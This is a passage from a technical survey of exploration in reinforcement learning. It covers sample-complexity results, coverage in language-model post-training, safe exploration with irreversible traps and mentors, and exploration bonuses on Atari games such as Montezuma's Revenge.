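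Chen and colleagues study a milder case, the *latent Markov decision process*. At the start of each episode, one of L environments is selected at random. The agent sees its state but not which environment it is in. One of their examples is a robot that moves around a city without weather sensors, even though the weather affects how it moves on the pavement. Without further assumptions, learning can take a number of episodes that is exponential in L.

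The problem becomes easier if the environments differ noticeably. Chen and colleagues call them δ-separated if, for every state and action, the probabilities of the next state differ by at least δ between any two environments (in total variation distance). They prove that, with L environments, learning to within ε of the best policy from a polynomial number of samples requires a horizon of at least about log(L/ε)/δ², and that a slightly longer horizon is enough. That horizon is roughly the number of steps an agent needs to work out which environment it is in. For 1,000 environments and an ε of 0.01, it is about 1,150 steps if δ is 0.1 and about 46 if δ is 0.5, ignoring constants. If the horizon is much shorter, the number of samples can be on the order of A^(H−2), as in the disguised lock. So a longer episode can make learning easier if the extra steps reveal which environment the agent is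 in.

### Conditions that restore polynomial sample counts

Other theorists looked for properties of an environment that make learning possible with few samples, however many states there are. Jiang and others introduced an influential one, *Bellman rank*, in 2017. Its definition starts from a set of candidate value functions, each a guess about how much every action is worth. A correct candidate's value for a state must equal, on average, the immediate reward plus its value for the next state. The average difference between the two sides is called the Bellman error.

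Each step of the episode has a table with one row for every policy that could collect data and one column for every candidate. Each cell holds the candidate's Bellman error on that policy's data. The Bellman rank, r, is the rank of this table, which is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums give all the others.

If r is small, an optimistic agent can learn quickly. In each round it follows the candidate that predicts the highest reward among those consistent with all the data so far. If the candidate is also consistent with the new data, its prediction is accurate and the policy is optimal. If not, the new row can't be a combination of earlier rows, because the candidate had zero error on all of those. This can happen at most r times per step, so the agent finishes after about r×H rounds, or 200 for a rank of 10 and a horizon of 20. With noisy data, it has to repeat each round enough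 times to estimate the errors.

Suppose the agent sees each door of the original corridor through a noisy camera, so that no two images are the same and visit counts are useless. If each image still shows whether the agent is at a door or in the side room, the rank is at most 2, because the agent can be in only two places at any given step. In the tree, almost every path to a leaf adds an independent row, so the rank is about as large as the number of leaves. Large numbers of observations are therefore manageable when they come from a small number of underlying situations that the agent can tell apart.

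*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the main broader conditions that followed. The *Bellman eluder dimension* replaces the rank with the length of the longest sequence of data distributions in which each can reveal errors that the earlier ones did not; *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) gives the formal definition. *Bilinear classes* require the Bellman error to be a product of two short vectors, one for the policy that collects the data and one for the candidate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that data collected under one candidate can then test all the others. With vectors of length r, the number of samples is polynomial in r and H and proportional to 1/ε², according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Bilinear classes also include problems in which the optimal state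 values and optimal action values are both linear in known features, so assuming that both functions are linear, rather than just one, avoids the exponential bounds.

The *decision-estimation coefficient* from *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) also gives lower bounds. It is exponentially large for problems where only the action values are linear, which recovers the negative results of Weisz and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues.

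### Few samples but too much computation

In the procedure above, the agent must find the most promising candidate among all those that fit the data, and there may be an enormous number of them. Du and colleagues note that the 2017 algorithm for problems of low Bellman rank needs few samples but is not computationally efficient.

Kane and colleagues proved in 2022 that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every reinforcement learning problem in which the optimal values of states and actions are both linear in known features. This holds even when there are only two actions and each action always leads to the same next state from a given state, although a polynomial number of samples is enough in that case. If NP = RP, fast randomised algorithms would exist for a huge class of problems believed to be intractable.

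The proof builds an environment from one of these puzzles, 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle has many true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause gives a value for each of three variables, and a solution must match at least one of those values in every clause. In the simplest version of the environment, each state is one complete setting of the variables. The agent sees a clause that the setting violates and chooses which of its three variables to flip. At least one choice brings it closer to the solution, where it receives a large reward. Elsewhere the expected reward is so small that a fast algorithm sees only zeros.

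An agent with unlimited computing time needs few samples here. It looks at one state, notes the violated clause, finds a setting that satisfies every clause noted so far, and looks at that state next. Each look reveals either a new clause or the solution, so the number of looks is at most one more than the number of clauses. But finding those settings requires solving the 3-SAT puzzle.

The follow-up *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the result by showing that, under a stronger assumption about 3-SAT, the running time must grow exponentially in a power of d or H, whichever is smaller. The difficulty comes only from noise in the rewards. Without that noise, an algorithm solves the problem in time proportional to d×H.

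### What a base model changes

These results describe agents that start with no useful policy, but reinforcement learning for language models starts from a pretrained *base model*, which already produces mostly sensible text. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) examines separately how the base model affects how much data learning needs and how much computation it needs.

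In their framework, a complete answer to a prompt is a single action. The goal is a policy with a high average reward that does not move too far from the base model. To express this, they subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. They count two costs:

- **Reward queries:** the number of answers that the algorithm sends for grading. Grading can be slow or expensive if it needs a person or a formal proof checker.
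- **Sampling queries:** the number of answers that the algorithm draws from a model. This stands in for running time. With the weak sampling oracle, the algorithm can draw only from the base model. With the strong one, it can draw from any policy in the class it is searching.

The *coverage coefficient* is the largest value, over all prompts and answers, of the optimal policy's probability of giving an answer divided by the base model's probability of giving it. If the optimal policy gives an answer with probability 0.5 and the base model gives it with probability one in a million, the coefficient is at least 500,000. An algorithm that only samples from the base model then needs a million attempts on average to see that answer once.

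If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty limits the coefficient to e^(1/β), because a policy that moved further from the base model would lose more in penalties than it gained in reward. In the example, if one answer earns 1 and every other earns 0, the optimal policy gives that answer a probability of 0.5 when β is about 0.072.

### Why coverage affects running time but not data

Foster and colleagues assume that the difference in reward between two answers is linear in d known features. The algorithm then has only d unknown weights to find, and each graded answer provides information about unsampled ones. XPO, an earlier algorithm that deliberately seeks informative answers, needs about d²/ε² reward queries, regardless of the base model's coverage. A passive method, which grades whatever the current model produces, can need as many reward queries as the coverage coefficient.

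Running time is different, because an algorithm can only use answers that it has sampled. The lower bound uses a single prompt with one hidden good answer, to which the base model gives a very low probability. Under the strong oracle, the algorithm can try other policies in the class, but only those whose weights point almost exactly in the right direction produce the hidden answer often. Searching for that direction takes a number of attempts exponential in d. The algorithm can instead draw from the base model until the answer appears, which takes about as many draws as the coverage coefficient. Any algorithm that grades far fewer answers than exist therefore has a running time of at least roughly the smaller of these two numbers.

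The bound applies to algorithms that obtain answers by sampling. Foster and colleagues note that other work assumes an optimisation oracle, which returns the highest-scoring answer for any given weights, and that the two kinds of access are not equivalent in general.

### SpannerSampling

Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses many samples and few reward queries. It works in two phases.

In the first phase, the algorithm draws many pairs of answers from the base model for each prompt. It computes the difference between the two answers' features and sends the pair for grading only if the pairs graded so far do not already cover that direction. Since there are only d independent directions, the number of graded pairs stays small however many the algorithm draws. This phase produces a small set of answers, which Foster and colleagues call a spanner, that together cover the directions that matter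 for the optimal policy.

In the second phase, the algorithm repeatedly fits a reward model to the graded answers and generates new ones by rejection sampling. It draws a candidate from the base model and keeps it with a probability that rises with its predicted reward. Where the spanner gives little information, the algorithm sets the predicted reward to zero. Otherwise, an overestimated reward could favour answers that the base model almost never produces, so rejection sampling would take far too long.

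The number of reward queries does not depend on coverage. The number of samples grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient, which matches the lower bound up to other factors, but those factors are large. With ten features, a β of 0.072, an ε of 0.05 and a coefficient of 500,000, the bounds give about 28,000 reward queries and about 7 × 10¹⁶ samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the sampling bound can be improved. After learning ends, the final policy still needs a number of base-model draws on the order of the coverage coefficient for each answer.

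### Why changing the training objective is not enough

Foster and colleagues prove that no *proper* algorithm can be efficient in both data and running time, under the same assumption about 3-SAT that Kane and colleagues used in 2023. An algorithm is proper if every answer it grades is a direct sample from some policy in the class. The result holds even if the running time may grow polynomially with e^(1/β), the largest possible coverage coefficient. It applies to simpler methods such as XPO, which change the training objective, for example by adding a novelty bonus, and let the model explore by sampling its own answers.

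The proof again uses a problem with a hidden puzzle. Every policy in the class gives almost all its probability to a useless blank answer, unless its weights encode a good solution to the puzzle. An algorithm that grades only answers sampled directly from these policies must either solve the puzzle or use up its queries on blank answers. SpannerSampling avoids this by drawing many answers from the base model, discarding the uninformative ones before grading, and later filtering candidates through a reward model. The theorem's restriction applies only to exploration, so the final policy can still be an ordinary model.

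Restarting from partial answers can reduce the running time further. If the optimal policy makes each of 20 tokens twice as likely as the base model does, the coefficient is 2²⁰, or about a million, for the whole answer but only 2 for each token. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm whose running time depends on the coefficient per token. It must be able to restart from partial answers, and it assumes that the optimal policy has a simple linear form at every token.

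### Later work on access, rewards and training

*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) isolates the effect of restarting by building a version of the combination lock into a language model. Along one hidden path, the model slightly favours the correct next token. After a wrong token, its choices are uniformly random. Unlike the agent in the corridor, the learner cannot choose its next action, so it has to wait for the model to produce each correct token by chance.

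Suppose there are two possible tokens at each of 100 steps, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.6. If every sample starts from the beginning, Rege's bound for identifying the last token is about 3 × 10²¹ samples. Seeing the model's full probabilities at every step of each sample doesn't help. If the learner can return to a partial answer and sample the next token from there, 38,100 samples recover the whole path with at least 95% probability.

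The number of reward queries needed also depends on the type of reward. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies rewards of 1 for exactly the right answer and 0 for anything else. If the base model gives the right answer a probability of α, the number of queries grows roughly as 1/α, which can be exponential in the answer's length when the base model almost never produces it. Foster and colleagues' result that coverage is unnecessary for data efficiency relies on a different assumption, that the grade of one answer can provide information about others. An exact-match reward gives the same zero to a near miss and to nonsense. Tasks with a single checkable answer are closer to the exact-match case, although a real model may still transfer what it learns from one prompt to another.

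If each token is graded as the model writes it, the cost no longer grows exponentially with length, just as the corridor is easy when the agent can recognise the side room. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested this on prompts that the base model had almost no chance of answering correctly. The average probability of the correct answer stayed at zero with final-answer rewards but rose with step-by-step rewards.

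Good coverage at the start can also disappear during training. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure coverage as the average number of draws needed to see an optimal answer. They construct a problem in which the base model needs at most six draws on average, yet REINFORCE, the basic method PPO builds on, can take exponentially many training steps to come close to the best policy. Each update changes an answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so a common, fairly good answer can gain faster than a rarer, better one. The average reward rises while the best answer becomes exponentially unlikely, and training then stalls. This happens even with exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause.

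A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't prevent it either. The penalty must be weak to allow a near-optimal final policy, and a weak penalty acts only after coverage has collapsed. Huang and colleagues prove that, for linear policies on fixed pretrained features, measuring the penalty from a recent version of the policy and regularly updating that reference solves the problem. The penalty can then be strong because each stage needs only a small improvement, and the total number of samples and training steps depends on how well the base model covers the best answers.

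## Proofs about irreversible mistakes, where full exploration is dangerous

Almost all the guarantees described so far apply when the agent restarts in every episode, so the agent loses at most one episode's reward from a mistake. An agent that drives a real car or performs surgery cannot restart after a mistake. Its environment may contain *traps*, states from which it can never recover the lost reward.

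The smallest example, from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, has two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0, and the agent does not know which is which. If it picks wrongly, it loses m points over m steps. If it tosses a coin, it loses m/2 on average. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss, because the agent learns which action was right only after it can no longer change its choice. Worst-case regret therefore grows in proportion to the horizon for every algorithm.

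### When an untried action is worth a trial

An agent with a prior estimate of the danger can at least weigh the odds. Suppose a known action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and an untried one gives 1 per step forever with probability q and otherwise gives 0. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, so with a γ of 0.99 it looks roughly 100 steps ahead. If we scale values so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 in total, staying with the known action is worth 0.5.

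If a bad trial wastes only one step, the agent then returns to the known action, which is worth 0.5γ measured from the start of the trial. The trial is worth q + (1−q) × 0.5γ, which is more than 0.5 when q exceeds 0.5(1−γ)/(1−0.5γ). If the effect of a bad trial is permanent, the trial is worth only q, so q must exceed 50% for the trial to be better than the known action.

| Discount factor γ | Steps the agent looks ahead, roughly | Smallest q if a bad trial costs 1 step | Smallest q if it costs 100 steps | Smallest q if it is permanent |
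|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9% | almost 50% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1% | 39% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |

When a mistake wastes only one step, a far-sighted agent should accept long odds, because that step is tiny compared with all the reward that may follow. When mistakes are permanent, looking further ahead doesn't change the odds it should accept, because the possible loss grows as fast as the possible gain. A mistake that delays the agent by 100 steps is nearly as bad as a permanent one if the agent looks 10 steps ahead, but only a modest loss if it looks 1,000 steps ahead.

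Proofs about regret also depend on the horizon. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the average regret per step of Thompson sampling goes to zero in a very broad class of environments, provided that the agent can recover from its mistakes. This means that an agent that behaved badly until some time must be able to do almost as well from then on as one that acted optimally from the start, with the difference vanishing as that time gets later. If γ is constant, an environment can fail this condition even though the agent can always find its way back to any state, because the time spent returning can always use up a significant share of the discounted future. If the agent's horizon keeps growing, that share shrinks to zero and such environments meet the condition.

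### Weak and strong asymptotic optimality

No agent can guarantee low regret where there are traps, so theorists have looked for a weaker standard. Lattimore and Hutter defined two versions of *asymptotic optimality*, the formal name for eventual optimality. Both concern the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best it can still achieve, so past damage doesn't count.

*Strong* asymptotic optimality requires this gap to shrink to zero, while *weak* asymptotic optimality requires only that the average gap over all steps so far shrink to zero. Suppose an agent has found the better of two buttons but still presses the worse one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It presses the worse button only 20 times in its first million steps, so it is weakly optimal, but it is not strongly optimal because it never stops pressing that button.

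Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no agent can be strongly optimal applies to deterministic policies, which always choose the same action after the same history. They also found that even weak optimality can be impossible for such policies if the agent looks very far ahead. Under one way of discounting, the number of steps the agent looks ahead grows in proportion to its age. To check for a delayed reward, it has to explore for about that many steps, so exploration never becomes a negligible share of its time.

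### Why a Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent applies the reasoning in the table to every choice. It may correctly calculate that exploring is no longer worthwhile, and it can then stay wrong forever.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5. Button B gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent's prior assigns 50% probability to B never giving a reward and 25% to B giving 1 from the beginning, and it spreads the remaining 25% over later starting times. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, trying B at the first step and switching to A if it gives 0 is worth 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from never trying B.

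Suppose the agent presses B at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that B will never give a reward rises to 102/103, or about 99%. Another press is worth at most 0.455, so the agent never presses B again. If B starts giving rewards at step 1,000, the agent gets half the reward it could from then on. This example has no trap, and a wasted press loses only one step, but the remaining chance of success is under 1%, far below the 9% required in the table.

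In 2010, Orseau proved that AIXI stops exploring, and the proof applies to every Bayes-optimal agent whose prior covers all computable environments. He called this failure the "good enough effect". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* sets out the argument using an environment where the agent can collect 1/2 per step by staying where it is, while exploring takes it down a path that gives almost no reward for as far as it looks ahead. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour accurately, so if it explored forever, the value it predicts at the start of each exploration would fall towards zero. But its prior gives the true environment some fixed weight, so its preferred plan must always have a predicted value of at least half that weight. This contradiction means the agent must stop exploring at some point. In a second environment, which is identical up to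 that point and then improves, the agent falls short of the best value by 1/2 forever.

A badly chosen prior can do far more damage. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for any computable policy, however poor, and any small positive number ε, there is a *dogmatic prior* under which a Bayes-optimal agent follows that policy for as long as its expected future reward stays above ε. The prior puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward forever after the first departure from it. Following the policy never produces evidence against this world, because it differs from the normal world only after a departure.

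With an ε of 0.1, the agent assigns a probability of about 91% to any departure from its policy being a trap. A departure is then worth at most 0.09, so the agent will stay forever with a policy that earns 0.11 per step, even if another would earn 1. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent on a policy that gets one bit in three right, when random guessing would get half. A long horizon is part of the problem, because an agent that counts only its next reward ignores later punishment and predicts well.

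Leike and Hutter built these priors to do harm, and the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls them unnatural. But there is no agreed definition of a natural prior that would exclude them.

### Agents that explore enough

An agent can avoid the good enough effect by exploring more than a Bayes-optimal agent would. BayesExp, for example, starts a burst of exploration whenever its expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Information gain measures how much the agent changes the probabilities it gives to different environments. The prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so the bursts become rarer, and the agent is weakly optimal as long as its lookahead does not grow too fast.

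Leike and colleagues adapted Thompson sampling to the same general setting. Since there are no episodes, their agent acts as if each sampled environment were the true one for as many steps as it plans ahead, then samples again. If the sampled environment overstates the achievable reward, the agent discovers this by acting on it. The true environment always retains some probability, so the agent keeps sampling it too. The expected gap between the agent's value and the best value goes to zero, although the agent may never stop making occasional bad choices.

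*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, meets the strong standard as long as its lookahead stays bounded. At every step, Inq considers exploratory plans of every length, and the more it expects to learn from a plan, the more likely it is to take that plan's next action.

Randomness allows Inq to do something no deterministic agent can. If an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, that probability shrinks to zero, but the agent still explores about 14 times on average in its first million steps and never stops for good. Lattimore and Hutter's negative result relies on there being a time after which the agent never again makes a long exploratory run, and for an agent like Inq there is no such time.

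### The destruction theorem

Cohen and colleagues proved that this much exploration is fatal in a dangerous environment. For any event, such as the agent's destruction, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it.

Here, an agent has *access* to an event if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed course of action would cause the event with at least some probability ε. Cohen and colleagues call an agent *incapacitated* if it has lost access to its own destruction. They argue that any capable agent in the real world has some way of destroying itself, so an agent that has lost every such way has lost most of its abilities. They accept that "incapacitated" does not suit a chess program, which never had the ability to destroy itself.

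The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, which is that no course of action brings nearly the maximum reward forever.

The proof starts by showing that the agent tries everything. Suppose it presses a red button five times and never again, although it has endless opportunities. Consider a second world that is identical to the real one except that the sixth press brings the maximum reward forever. The agent's history is consistent with both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second world it could get the maximum reward at any time by pressing the button again, and by No Heaven its actual rewards stay well short of that. A strongly optimal agent has to approach the best value in every computable world, including this one, so it must press the button a sixth time. The same argument then requires a seventh press, and it works for any computable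 sequence of actions of any finite length.

If an agent that explores fully keeps getting the chance to take a course of action that destroys it with probability at least ε each time, it will keep taking it. Its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1−ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 1%, that bound is about 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000.

The No Heaven assumption matters because an agent that already earns almost the maximum would gain nothing in the second world. BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq try everything even without the assumption. The conclusion is slightly milder for weakly optimal agents, which either suffer the event or end up in a position where the steps that offer an opportunity for it no longer make up a lasting share of the total.

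Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret fall into traps in environments that have them. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, because past losses do not count, so it is more surprising that it also leads to destruction. But the theorem describes what happens in the limit and gives no timescale, so it does not show that an agent with a limited lifespan will probably be destroyed in that time.

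### The authors' conclusion and the objections to it

Cohen and colleagues write that, given their theorem, it seems reasonable for the Bayes-optimal agent to stop exploring once it decides the risk is no longer worth taking. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he could never settle the question.

They suggest that artificial agents may need something like parenting. Parents arrange a child's surroundings so that the child can recover from most mistakes, such as breaking an arm, and they prevent irreversible ones. By adulthood, the child should know enough to recognise which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

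In a forum post about *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one of its authors wrote more bluntly that exploration is not safe, so a person or some other trusted party should do it for the agent. A commenter asked why the paper did not simply recommend Bayes-optimality. The author replied that a Bayes-optimal agent does balance learning and safety better, but nothing guarantees that the balance is right, since almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. The dogmatic priors are an extreme case of this.

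Another commenter objected that the theorem covers agents that must do well in every possible universe, including ones where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The commenter argued that a person knows this won't happen and can do well without exhaustive exploration. The author agreed that a good policy for the real world exists but replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

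The objection does make the theorem less applicable in practice. The proof depends on a world in which the sixth press of the button leads to paradise, and an agent that can rule out such worlds in advance has no reason to press. The author's reply still holds for cases like a new drug or an unfamiliar road, where general knowledge of physics does not settle whether the outcome will be good or fatal.

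A third commenter concluded that even weak optimality is too strong a requirement and asked what weaker guarantee would still be useful. The author had no good general answer and offered only the paper's proposal, in which the agent learns from a mentor.

### Assuming that every mistake is recoverable

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, sort approaches to the problem into those that assume all errors are recoverable, those that give the agent prior knowledge, and those that give it outside help.

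By far the most common approach is to assume that every mistake is recoverable, either because the agent is reset regularly or because it can get from any state to any other. This is accurate in a simulator, but on a real road no amount of good driving afterwards makes up for a crash. Cohen and colleagues also point out that this assumption is unusually harmful when it is false. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another, but an algorithm designed as if every mistake were recoverable ignores the mistakes that matter most.

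An agent can instead try to make the assumption true by taking only actions from which it can probably return. It needs to know enough about its surroundings to judge whether it can get back, and it gives up anything it could reach only by an irreversible action.

### Constraints and pessimism about the unknown

Prior knowledge can take the form of a cautious policy that already works, together with a limit on how much harm the agent may do while it improves. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses both in a method called SOOPER. Each step gives a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost per episode must stay below a budget.

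Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy for the rest of the episode. The estimate includes a penalty wherever the learned model of the environment is uncertain. If the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4, the agent may take the action when the estimate is 5, but the cautious policy takes over when it is 6.

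The agent explores freely only inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends wherever the cautious policy would take over in reality, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would earn. It therefore learns to avoid these handovers when it can safely earn more. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that would make the model more accurate, which allows its estimates to be less pessimistic.

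Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The controller acted 60 times per second, and delays in steering and measurement made the task harder. The cautious policy came from a simulator, and training continued on the real car. Over five repetitions, the final policy earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious one, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training.

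Their proof guarantees the same in general, with high probability, but only if the designers start with a cautious policy that is safe under every model that is still plausible, and if the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. The limit also applies to expected total cost, so it does not rule out a rare disaster. Wendl and colleagues list limits on particular dangerous states as future work, along with learning without resets, where traps matter most.

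Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, handle uncertainty by drawing a finite number of possible models and requiring the agent to respect the constraints in all of them at once. This approximates planning for the worst case, which is too hard to compute exactly. But a finite sample can miss a hazard. If 10% of the plausible models contain it, 20 independent draws will all miss it about 12% of the time. Vignola and colleagues prove that their method stays safe throughout learning with high probability under certain regularity conditions, and report safe and efficient exploration in simulation and on real robots.

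### Learning from a mentor

An agent can learn what an untried action does by watching a mentor instead of risking the action itself. In Cohen and colleagues' design, an agent called *Mentee* either takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs or lets the mentor choose. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to defer.

In any computable environment, if Mentee's lookahead is bounded, the probability that it defers to its mentor provably goes to zero, and its expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. Deferral fades because deferring at a steady rate would give Mentee unlimited information, while its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn. Once Mentee has nothing more to learn from the mentor, it can predict accurately what the mentor's policy would earn, so it would notice if its own policy were earning less.

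Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell was a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Other cells sometimes gave a reward of 1. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than its mentor and more than BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps.

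The guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee may still enter a trap while doing what it wrongly calculates to be best. The mentor must also be trustworthy. Cohen and colleagues think it would be better for the mentor to veto dangerous actions if the mentor can recognise the danger in time. But in a complex environment, a mentor may avoid a disastrous sequence of actions only because the sequence is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise it when the agent starts on it.

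Plaut and colleagues prove a stronger result, with a rate, for an agent that is never reset. They measure regret by comparing separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting state. An agent that falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided therefore accumulates regret at every later step, even though it could still count as asymptotically optimal.

Before acting, their agent compares its current state with earlier ones in which the mentor demonstrated the same action. If none is close enough, it asks for help. This assumes that what is safe in one state is probably safe in a similar one. The states must be closer for longer runs, because small risks add up. An extra risk of one in a million per step amounts to a 63% chance of catastrophe over a million steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore make sure that the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, goes to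 zero as the run gets longer.

Both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the length of the run, T, so the agent needs help less and less often. They grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, an agent with one dimension asks about 32,000 questions in a million steps, or 3% of the time. With ten dimensions it asks about 530,000, more than half the time, and it would need a run of about 10⁴⁴ steps to bring the share down to 1%. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely better than proportional to T when n is large, and they suggest that collecting a set of examples in advance could improve them greatly.

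Plaut and colleagues know of only two earlier papers that use outside help to bound regret on reward in environments with traps. Both assume a finite number of states, so the agent can eventually ask about every one. In one, by Kosoy (2019), the agent can outperform a mediocre mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, but their agent needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an open problem.

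They also want to know how an agent could be cautious without a mentor. It might learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning. Their current model cannot represent this, because the agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

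## Experiments with agents in video games and simulated worlds

A video game restarts after a fatal mistake, so an agent can explore it without the traps described in the previous section. Researchers developed much of *deep reinforcement learning*, which uses neural networks for function approximation, on games and other simulated worlds. They have also used these worlds to measure how much experience exploration takes in environments that were not designed as worst cases.

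### Montezuma's Revenge

The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of about 60 Atari 2600 games that researchers use as a shared test. Montezuma's Revenge is probably the hardest of them to explore. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps. To earn the first points, the player has to climb down a ladder, get past a moving skull and pick up a key. An agent that presses buttons at random almost always dies before reaching the key, so it gets no reward to learn from and keeps pressing at random. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, report that most published agents had an average score close to zero and never saw most of the rooms.

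Because screens rarely repeat exactly, Bellemare and colleagues replaced the visit counts in the novelty bonus with *pseudo-counts*. A density model estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. If a screen's probability is ρ before the model trains on it once more and ρ′ afterwards, its pseudo-count is ρ(1−ρ′)/(ρ′−ρ). If the probability doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, the pseudo-count is about 1, as if the agent had seen the screen once before. If it rises from 0.01 to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99. Training on one screen also raises the probability of similar screens, so a screen can be familiar even if that exact image has never appeared.

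The bonus was 0.05/√(pseudo-count + 0.01), so it was 0.5 for an entirely new screen and fell to about 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.005 at 99. After 50 million frames, or about ten days of continuous play, the agent consistently got through 15 of the 24 rooms. One run reached 6,600 points within 100 million frames.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced a simpler measure of novelty in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. They fix one neural network with random weights and train a second to predict the first network's output on each screen the agent sees. The second network predicts well on screens like those it has trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error serves as the agent's bonus for exploring. Their agent was the first to beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state, and it occasionally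 completed the first level.

Go-Explore, which followed in 2019, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, returns to it by reloading a saved state of the game, and explores at random from there. A later stage trains a policy to reproduce the best runs reliably. Reloading has the same advantage as restarting from partial answers in Rege's construction. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) gives Go-Explore's score as 400,000 points.

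### The same bonuses on other games

These scores came from different learning algorithms and very different amounts of data. The work on random network distillation used 1.97 billion frames, about a year of continuous play, compared with 100 million for pseudo-counts. Ali Taïga and colleagues therefore put each bonus into the same agent, Rainbow, and trained it for 200 million frames. Rainbow combines several improvements to DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm that estimates the value of each action with a neural network and usually uses ε-greedy exploration.

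On Montezuma's Revenge, pseudo-counts and random network distillation both averaged close to 5,000 points, far above ε-greedy. Random network distillation, the newer of the two exploration bonuses, did no better than pseudo-counts.

The bonuses' advantage did not carry over to six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, such as Pitfall! and Private Eye. No bonus was visibly better than ε-greedy, and ε-greedy won by a wide margin on Gravitar. Researchers had classed these games as hard because DQN with ε-greedy failed on them. Rainbow did much better with the same random exploration, so at least part of the difficulty was in learning from the data.

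On games that are easy to explore, the bonuses helped little or not at all. Random network distillation matched ε-greedy on a standard set of five games, four of them easy, but never beat it. One version of pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy on every game in the set except Seaquest. A bonus changes what the agent is rewarded for, which can hurt when the game's own score is already a good guide. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised performance on a few and lowered it by a roughly equal amount on others.

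The bonuses' weak results were not explained by tuning on Montezuma's Revenge or by too little training, since the overall result stayed the same when their settings were tuned on easier games and when agents trained for a billion frames on the hard games. Ali Taïga and colleagues suspect that much of the apparent progress in exploration came from better learning agents and from researchers concentrating on one game.

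### Where results stand in 2025 and 2026

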